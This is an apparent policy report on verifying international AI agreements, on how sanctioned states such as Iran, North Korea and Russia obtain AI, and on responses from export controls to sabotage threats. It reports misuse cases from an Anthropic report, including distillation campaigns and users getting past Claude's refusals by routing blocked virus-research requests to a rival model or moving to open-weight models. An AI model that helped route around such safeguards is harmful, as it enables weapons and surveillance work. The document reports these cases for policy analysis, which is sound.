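Engineers have begun to test these ideas. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, asks governments and AI companies which claims they most want to check, because some tools can check only one claim. In the company's first test of provable memory wiping, one rack of machines took about a day and more than 100 terabytes remained unwiped, which is far from a wipe every few minutes.

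Devices inside the chips could provide the most detail. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to a nearby server. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn that new security features would take years to reach enough chips, and that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They think engineers could build separate devices and attach them to existing machines after as little as several months of focused work.

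Estimates of when these methods will be ready vary. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, expects monitoring technology within one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Cankaya aims to design a system that governments could install within weeks or months using existing parts, and invites experts to find mistakes in the paper. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get round the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

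### Whistle-blowers and overlapping layers

Whistle-blower programmes need no new technology. Scher and colleagues point out in their draft agreement that a data centre depends on many people, including AI researchers, equipment sellers and cooling technicians. If 500 people know of a violation and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 92 per cent. With 50 people, it is 22 per cent.

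Those chances are invented, and they could be far lower in a closed state, as the long secrecy of the Soviet germ programme suggests. If American engineers can speak out more safely than Chinese engineers, whistle-blowing will reveal more to China than to the United States. A meter or a cable device works the same way in both countries, so a democracy has particular reason to insist on technical checks.

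Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One is built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and the other three are whistle-blowing, interviews and national intelligence. Suppose three layers each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation. If they fail independently, together they have a 66 per cent chance, which meets the 60 per cent threshold that none could meet alone. But if all three rely on records from the same ministry, one forgery could defeat them all, and the chance stays at 30 per cent.

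Layers of verification should fail for different reasons, so that one can catch what another misses. Smuggled chips don't appear in the factory register, but they still need electricity. Running them inside a factory can hide their power use, but someone has to install and repair them, and that person may talk. A small, loyal crew might instead misuse chips at a declared site, where the recorded codes could expose the misuse.

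### How long a hidden project could last

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s running constantly could complete a training run of 10²⁷ calculations in two years. At the same rate, 100,000 would take about five months but draw roughly 160 megawatts.

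Breaking a stricter rule takes much less hardware. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousand times fewer. On Parshall's assumptions, about 20 chips could reach that total in two years. This helps explain why the draft would monitor clusters larger than 16 chips, and why enforcing it would mean looking for sites that satellites cannot distinguish from ordinary buildings.

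Parshall also uses two years as the deadline for detection, because under such an agreement a longer run would be overtaken by one started later with better chips and methods. The 95 per cent chance of finding a site by then is a target used to work out how many inspections are needed, not a forecast that inspectors would succeed.

The AI Futures Project is more hopeful. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a military project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That decade does not measure how long the project could stay hidden. Of today's 20.2 million chips, 1.5 per cent is about 300,000, which is less than half of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips, although the two figures use different units. Locating 98.5 per cent would therefore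 probably require China to declare most of the smuggled chips. The estimate also depends on how fast training methods improve. In the same plan, the AI Futures Project accepts that agreements that work without trust would become impossible if a university's computers could one day train a dangerous model.

A state might also try to hide a data centre on the sea floor. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build such sites large enough to train the most advanced models, and notes that earlier work had not seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that several methods together make it highly unlikely that a training run spread over many sites could stay secret. MIRI campaigns for the agreement that these methods would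 support, and none of the estimates has yet been tested against a state that was actually trying to hide.

### Why rules on use are harder to check

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months. The finished model is a file that someone can copy in far less time and run on much less hardware. Aarne and Petrie note that a state would need to tamper with many chips to evade a limit on development, but only a few to break a rule on how people use a model. It might need to tamper with just one to steal a powerful model from a protected system. So inspectors who want to check every use must know where every copy is.

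The computation may also look harmless. A model that searches a program for security flaws does the same work whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A chip that steers a drone may be unable to detect whether the drone carries parcels or bombs.

Checking that humans control weapons combines these problems. Inspectors could confirm that one drone's software waits for an officer's approval, but the drone's owner could replace that software overnight, and other drones might never have had the restriction. A tamper-resistant chip could block the new software, but Aarne and Petrie do not know how to stop an army from replacing the chip when war begins, or how to let a rival check the installation without learning too much about the weapon.

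This is why Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" extent today and to a "limited" extent after five years of serious effort. Aarne and Petrie see some hope in reciprocity, since two armies might each keep proving their compliance as long as the other did. But either could stop at any time, most likely at the start of a war, when the rule would matter most. An understanding like the one Bessent described after Shenzhen therefore depends mostly on each government's interest in keeping it.

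Limits on research fall somewhere in between. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared laboratories. A new training method can exist in one researcher's notebook, so inspectors have less hardware to check than they would under a limit on large training runs.

### Whether inspection needs trust

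Sceptics can object that verification needs the trust it is meant to replace. The Chinese army would have reason to keep American devices out of its data centres, and the Pentagon to refuse Chinese ones, because a device that can observe a rival's computing might also steal its models. Fear of hidden flaws is reasonable even when a design is public. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

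Engineers can reduce the problem by having each side build its own checking device. Both devices would process the same data, and the system would raise an alarm if their results differed. A flaw in the American device would then not compromise the Chinese one, or vice versa. In Cankaya's design, the two sides never have to trust the same digital component. Simpler parts, which both can inspect, limit what information leaves the building, and guards and cameras watch for tampering. Harack and colleagues would put the sealed computers in a neutral data centre that the two governments build and secure together.

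Random testing also helps. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if testers thoroughly examine one in every 1,000 finished devices, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 secretly altered devices. This assumes that they can recognise an altered device. Cankaya acknowledges that an attacker can also practise in private on a copy of the system until an attack works reliably before using it.

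Governments would still have to decide how to respond when a technical check gives an ambiguous result. If a system examines a million pieces of work a day and wrongly flags one in a million, it will produce one false alarm a day on average. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every alarm as cheating, but a cheater could go unnoticed if they dismissed them all as faults. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree beforehand on steps that reveal progressively more information until they can tell a fault from a violation. Rivals would still need enough goodwill to follow those steps during a crisis, and the invasion of Iraq showed the danger of reading too much into uncertain evidence.

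Inspections also require the host's continued consent. If it expels inspectors, as North Korea did, other states may presume that it is cheating, but they cannot see what it does next. It also keeps its chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that if an agreement based only on verification broke down, both sides could immediately use large stocks of chips for the work the agreement had banned. Chips with built-in enforcement of the rules could delay this. But a state that found a way to unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked would gain a bigger advantage than it could by cheating under inspection.

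## How isolated and sanctioned states obtain AI

A government that stays outside every AI agreement can use AI without building the large data centres that inspectors would look for. North Korea, Iran and Russia are under heavy sanctions, and none has trained a model that matches the best American or Chinese ones. They still use AI for cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons research, and much of it comes from abroad.

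### Four routes

An isolated or sanctioned state can train models at home, run open-weight models from abroad, use foreign commercial services under false identities, or copy a foreign model by distilling it or stealing its weights (its trained parameters). Distillation and theft give different results.

| Route | Ability it gives | What it requires | Can the foreign developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
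| Training at home | Far behind the best models, unless the state has many thousands of advanced chips | Chips, electricity, researchers | No |
| Running open-weight models | Some months behind the best | Anything from one graphics card to a few servers | No, once it has published the model |
| Commercial services under false identities | Close to the best, with safeguards | Accounts that hide the user's location | Yes, if it notices |
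| Copying by distillation | Somewhat behind the original | Access to the original, and chips to train the copy | Partly, by blocking access |
| Copying by theft of weights | Equal to the best at the time of the theft | A successful theft, and servers to run the model | No, after the theft |

Open-weight models are the cheapest way to get the abilities that leading models had a year ago. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found that open-weight models were rapidly closing the gap with closed ones. Some need very little hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card from 2016. At the same compression, DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, would take up about 336 gigabytes and need five of the 80-gigabyte chips that Nvidia began selling in 2020. Leeron Walter of the data-protection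 company Teramind told Fortune (2026) that Iran does not need a Western service for AI-assisted attacks, because it can download models such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's.

Commercial services offer stronger models and require no special hardware, but the provider can refuse requests and close accounts. Distillation is far more demanding, and the large campaigns that companies have disclosed were Chinese. Isolated states can still benefit from these campaigns. If a Chinese company copies some of an American model's abilities and publishes the resulting weights, North Korea can download them without contacting the American company.

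### What Anthropic caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, is the most detailed public evidence on the use of commercial services. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from fraud to weapons. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so users there had to hide their location.

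Six of the cases concerned conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

| Country | Purpose | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One rocket test, which apparently failed |
| China | Control software and a proposal for a naval anti-torpedo system | A proposal of more than 200 pages |
| China | Software for planning attacks on radar and air defences | Twelve versions, with a scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
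| China | Research on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings written for senior officials |
| Russia | A drone swarm able to attack people without human approval | Tests in simulation and on circuit boards |
| Russia | Purchases of European goods with military uses, despite trade controls | Requests to suppliers, and some orders for government or defence customers |

Not all of these users worked for a government. Anthropic thinks the Russian drone developers were freelancers, and it could not verify their claim that the Ministry of Defence funded them. AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not say whether the Yemeni group belonged to the Houthis, the Iranian-aligned movement that controls most of northern Yemen. China's foreign ministry told reporters it was unaware of the report and opposed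 smears against China. The Russian embassy in Washington did not reply.

In a separate case, a user linked to Iran had Claude compile public information on American warships and personnel in the region into handbooks with targeting recommendations. The user had also used the account to work on software for mass surveillance inside Iran. Anthropic banned the account and informed authorities. It did not report any attack that used the handbooks.

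Governments also used Claude to watch their own citizens. In Mali, a consultant probably working with the state intelligence service built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. He removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes files on individuals. In Iran, two units that Anthropic linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies built surveillance tools, and one claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. Chinese users linked to the state compiled files on religious leaders, Uyghurs abroad and citizens likely to file complaints against officials. One operation tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria.

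Partners of the United States also appear in the report. Anthropic linked, with high confidence, a covert campaign against critics of the United Arab Emirates to Emirati officials. It also banned an account that it connected to an apparently Israeli and Singaporean surveillance company, which was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf.

Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. It counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to train several versions of its Qwen models, whose weights it has often published. Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the distilled models.

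Anthropic found that DeepSeek had also passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One of those customers was handling data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence. A user in a sanctioned state could therefore use an American model without knowing it.

### What one company's report can show

These cases are good evidence that people in sanctioned states used an American model for military and police work, but they do not show how common such use is. Anthropic's six weapons cases imply about seven weapons projects in all if it catches nine in ten, but about 60 if it catches one in ten.

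Anthropic cannot see what anyone does with an open-weight model either. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way. Mali's surveillance system already ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but left the system running. The Yemeni group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

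A request that one model refuses can also go to a competitor's model. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes a state-backed project to alter a virus, intended for a military research institute. Claude blocked the most sensitive requests, and the platform the researchers were using sent them to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

How much the help mattered is hardest to judge. Anthropic says the weapons developers already had relevant expertise and hardware, and nobody can know how much they would have achieved without Claude. The company also has reasons to publicise such cases, which advertise its vigilance and support its argument for tighter controls on China. OpenAI, by contrast, has an incentive to play down the harm. It told the Financial Times that its models, with their safeguards, offered Iranian users no novel cyber capabilities.

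### Iran

In 2021, Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, told the country to become one of the top ten in AI. *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), by the American security company Recorded Future, recounts that in August 2024 he urged Iran to master the technology and warned that a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might one day regulate it. He seems to have seen the prospect of regulation as a reason to hurry.

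Iran's spending on AI has not matched its ambitions. Reported figures conflict, but by one of them Iran spent about $100 million in the year to March 2025, compared with roughly $1.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates and $2 billion in Saudi Arabia. Its research is stronger, and its best universities were level with or ahead of Russia's in AI publications and citations, though far behind China's. An Iranian vice-president claims that the country ranks between 12th and 14th in creating AI knowledge, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). Even a high rank in research would not give Iran the chips to train large models.

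Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial AI, told The National (2025) that Iranian models were impressive but small, and that developers ended up relying on smuggled chips. Iran's main project is a national AI platform, unveiled in March 2025 and developed with Sharif University of Technology, which is under sanctions for its military ties. The platform's developers used open-source software and designed the platform to keep working if Iran cut itself off from the internet. In early April 2026, Israeli and American air strikes severely damaged the data centre that hosted the platform's core, along with AI laboratories at Sharif, according to the Financial Times' *How Iran's military harnesses ChatGPT*.

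Iran says it has put AI into its missiles, drone swarms and air defences, a claim repeated in PressTV's *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026). The 2026 war with the United States and Israel gave outsiders a chance to check. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) found no public examination of a downed Iranian drone between 28 February and 1 June that identified AI components. Iran hardly mentioned AI in its missiles during the war, although its commanders had boasted of it beforehand. Nicole Grajewski, who studies the Iranian military at Sciences Po in Paris, told the Financial Times that the pattern of Iran's first strikes might indicate that it had used simple AI to plan them.

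The evidence is stronger for hacking and propaganda, where security companies found traces of AI in Iranian malware and fake videos. Recorded Future concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of existing Iranian methods but had very likely not created new ones. In one campaign against Iranian activists, investigators found that AI had not compensated for the attackers' weak technical understanding.

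Open-weight models may matter more to Iran than any of this, but outsiders can see little of their use. In *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (The Washington Institute, November 2026), Hamdi Malik treats Anthropic's cases as a glimpse of what Iran and its allied militias may be doing with models that no company monitors. He argues that powerful models running on Iran's own systems could open a new stage in its use of AI. Iranians are known to adapt open models; the company Part AI has published Persian versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Analysts quoted by the Financial Times thought Iran was almost certainly using AI on closed networks in ways that outsiders could not easily see. That is plausible, but it is an inference from Iran's needs and habits.

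### North Korea

North Korea founded an AI research institute in 2013, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea's AI Development Raises Sanctions Concerns, Report Says*. North Korean scientists publish far less on AI than those in leading countries, though 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) warns that the publication count leaves out domestic journals and is a poor measure of technical skill.

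In 2026 the Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean research centre, examined recent papers from North Korean universities and concluded that the country probably had working facial recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and visual tracking. The Human Rights Foundation, which summarised the findings, says that most of the hardware dated from 2016 to 2018 or was second-hand and smuggled. Ground News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* lists older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips. All four abilities are useful for surveillance, and none needs a frontier model. However, the institute had to rely on papers, which can exaggerate what a system does in practice.

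North Korea's armed forces want more AI. The ruling party's congress in 2026 listed AI among its "special strategic assets", together with anti-satellite weapons and electronic warfare, according to the British defence institute RUSI. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) reports that the country is also experimenting with autonomous systems and attack drones, some of them at an early stage.

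North Korea's most distinctive method is to get its people hired by foreign companies. Thousands of its computer specialists work remotely under false identities and send their pay home. According to 38 North, they use AI to write applications and answer interview questions. One applied to an AI organisation through a recruiter in Florida, and about 20 other companies expressed interest in him for AI jobs the same day. Some have orders to steal their employers' technology. Even those who steal nothing learn skills they can take home, and new research units, such as the intelligence service's Research Center 227, appear to collect this knowledge near the main universities.

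North Korea also gets help from Russia. Kim Kwang Hyok, director of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, has said that North Korea sends students and researchers there but that sanctions remain a major barrier, according to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025). North Korea could also rent computing power from foreign cloud companies, as hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services* notes. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026) says it may be illicitly acquiring advanced graphics cards for its hackers.

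For a state like North Korea, money is less of an obstacle than getting chips, the electricity to run them and enough people who know how to use them. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. That would have paid for a large training run at the time, if the government could have met those other needs.

### Russia

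Russia has a larger economy than Iran or North Korea, and two of its big technology companies, Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber, train their own language models. But Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, partly from the weights of Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5. Yandex's most powerful known supercomputer, Chervonenkis, uses 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips that the company bought before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought wider sanctions.

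Small chips are easier to obtain and are enough for weapons. In June 2025, Ukrainian specialists took apart an upgraded Iranian-designed Shahed drone that Russia had fired at Ukraine. They found an Nvidia module and a thermal camera, which together could identify a target and steer the drone without satellite navigation. The module is a commercial product for robots, so a seller might have no reason to suspect that it would be used in a weapon.

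Russia also steals technology. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking espionage operation that used Claude against Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and drone makers. It linked the operation to a group that others associate with the Russian state. The operators took the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it functioned.

Russia's partnerships with Iran and North Korea mean that each state can gain from what another has bought, stolen or tested in battle. Russia reportedly sent Iran tactical advice and components of modified Shahed drones during the 2026 war. Recorded Future considers it plausible that the transfers included drones with AI, but found no confirmation. Any such drones would be an improved version of Iran's own design, with an American module inside.

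### Could such a state build the most dangerous systems?

A rogue state that trained a frontier model in secret would be a serious problem for any agreement on AI development. At 2026 costs, none of the isolated states could train one at home. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations and cost about $490 million. The number of calculations in the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, which suggests at least 2 × 10²⁷ for the largest run in 2026.

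Under Parshall's assumptions about hidden data centres, a state would need about 160,000 H100 chips to finish such a run in six months. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $4 billion, about 40 times Iran's reported AI spending for a year. A site of that size would be very hard to hide from satellites. Yandex's supercomputer, working at 40 per cent of its top speed, would need roughly 300 years for the same run. Russia might manage a frontier run if China supplied the chips, but the decision would then rest partly with Beijing.

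The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that cost $490 million in 2025 would cost about $61 million two years later and $22 million after three, even if chips became no cheaper. Iran could afford that, but it would have little reason to spend the money if it could download an equally good model for free.

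A state does not need the best AI to do serious harm, although it would need something close to it to win the kind of race that the game models describe. In a contest between armies, a model that lags a year behind the enemy's is a handicap. But last year's model is as dangerous to a hospital with outdated software as it was last year, unless the hospital has improved its defences. The same holds for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. All of the surveillance and weapons cases in Anthropic's report involved models below the company's most powerful classes.

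Stealing the weights is the only way an isolated state could own a frontier model without training one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to attempt this, and North Korea and Russia both have skilled hackers. Anthropic's seven categories of misuse do not include weight theft, but a team that monitors accounts might not be the one to detect it.

A state that stole a model would still need chips to run it. If each copy of a large model needed 16 advanced chips, a state with 1,000 such chips could run about 60 copies, while the company it stole from might run many thousands. The state also could not train a successor on so few chips, so the stolen model would be an advantage only until open-weight models caught up. At the current gap that would take months, but it could take years if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

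## What can be done about a state that stays outside the rules

Governments can respond to a state that stays outside the rules by withholding the chips it needs, shutting it out of trade, threatening or using force, or offering it something in return for accepting limits. They have tried versions of all four against nuclear programmes. A response suited to an isolated state such as North Korea may be useless or dangerous against a great power such as China.

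### Withholding chips

An export control bars companies from sending listed goods to certain places without a licence. The American controls on AI chips also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to manufacturers in Taiwan as well as to Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. The controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

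| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington requires licences for advanced chips and chip-making equipment going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | It extends the controls to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing for the whole world and covers some model weights | Tighter on paper |
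| May 2025 | Trump's administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the government gets 25 per cent | Looser |
| November 2026 | Washington requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, said the latest rule would stop companies from getting round them by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo with more computing power than about 760 H100 chips. On Parshall's figures, that many chips could do 10²⁵ calculations in about six months, enough training for the EU to presume that a model carries systemic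 risk. A Chinese company could also rent from several unlinked data centres without any of them passing the limit.

The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It designates them as having an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

Smugglers have had years to find ways around the controls. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which shell companies and false paperwork moved chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese universities on an American blacklist also obtained Nvidia chips, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power.

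In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smuggling was taking place. Nvidia's knowledge matters legally because American export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November 15 specialists in national security and AI policy asked the Justice Department to examine whether the company had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. The government has been careless too. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that it approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

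Even leaky controls can slow a programme. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But the controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. According to Mills, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI server chips fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, when Chinese companies held 41 per cent. Beijing was already promoting domestic chips before 2022, so the controls explain only part of the change. As Chinese production grows, withholding American chips will have less effect.

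Chip controls do little to stop an isolated state from using an open-weight model, which needs few chips to run. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some advanced models but exempted published ones, and the November 2026 rule removed that control. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and American law cannot stop them. Denying chips to North Korea can still keep it out of a race to build the most powerful AI, but does little to stop its hackers, who need only one good model.

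### Barring trade with uncertified countries

A trade ban could put pressure on states that already have the chips they need. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
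3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries.
4. Members also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
5. After a transition period, a country must have both bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

Sanctions are often weakened because each government would rather leave the cost of punishing an offender to others. The fifth step addresses this by making any government that keeps trading with the offender risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that this stricter version of the system could collapse if one large market left.

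Civil aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. Other governments decide how to respond, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can restrict flights by airlines from countries that fall short. It downgraded India in January 2014, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and got its rating back 15 months later.

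The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, checks whether a country has the necessary laws and whether they work in practice. It puts countries with weak controls on a grey list and the worst on a black list. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its national income on average.

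Financial blacklists and airline bans put pressure on countries that want to do business abroad. The FATF has blacklisted North Korea, and the EU has banned most of the country's state airline's planes since 2006, but North Korean hackers still steal and launder cryptocurrency. Great powers can also escape the worst penalties. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but repeatedly turned down Ukraine's requests to blacklist it.

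The political scientist Nicholas Miller found a similar pattern in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Since the late 1970s, the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions appear to fail once imposed because the states that go ahead anyway mostly have little to lose or misjudged Washington's resolve. A ban on AI trade would probably also keep trading countries inside the rules but fail to bring North Korea in. It would also need lasting support from the great powers. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

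Customs officers would find AI harder to check than aircraft, because a plane has a registration they can read, while a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car. The standards could also exclude more countries than intended. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments might have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Neither the United States nor China licenses all such models, so neither would qualify today. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a country could keep its certificate even if its army ignored every rule on weapons.

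### Threatening to sabotage a project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state might first use cyberattacks to spoil a training run and then, if the rival continued, destroy its data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage either side from racing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that rivals may end up in such a standoff by default.

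The threat works only if states can see a dangerous project in time. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about such a project would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, with no obvious moment to attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that states could act when a rival's AI systems began designing their successors without human help. They say that most forecasts put months or years between that point and superintelligence. A rival could still hand research over to AI so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Delaney includes this objection in his review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

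An attack must also be able to stop the project. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that an attack could work, because the largest data centres are hard to bury, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. But a government that expected sabotage could reduce these weaknesses by spreading its training over many sites and protecting them better, although this would slow the project down.

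The greatest danger is that an attack leads to a wider war. Mazarr thinks the two sides would watch each other with growing paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed warnings and limited first steps would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing also raises the risk of escalation, but points out that deterrence works only if the main governments already believe in it.

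If the United States leads, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are his personal judgements and are not fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects retaliation.

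An attack on an isolated state would carry less risk of a world war, but some isolated states can retaliate too. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but held back, partly because North Korea could have shelled Seoul. North Korea has since acquired nuclear weapons. A state that only runs copied models may also have no large data centre to bomb.

### Treaties that allow force

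The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that parties to a ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues turns this idea into a legal clause. If there is credible evidence that any state, including one that never joined, is building superintelligence, members may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. Except in emergencies, they must first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. They must explain publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

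The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence, but many international lawyers reject that justification when a threat is not imminent. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that has not consented to it, so the clause could not make an attack on such a state lawful. It could still keep the United States and China from fighting each other over the attack, which would be valuable. At first, the body that reviews whether an attack was justified would include only the United States and China, the two states most able to carry one out.

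In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that such a treaty would seldom need force, because once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, fear of the conflict it would cause might be enough to hold them back. This is plausible for governments that share the fear, but fear is less likely to restrain a ruler who thinks the danger is exaggerated or who expects to lose power anyway.

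### What attacks on nuclear sites achieved

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb ten years later, and only defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it.

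Syria reacted differently in September 2007, when Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Assad not to retaliate, and outsiders have found no sign that he rebuilt the reactor. Syria had relied on foreign designs and expertise, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war, so the raid may not be the only reason he apparently did not rebuild.

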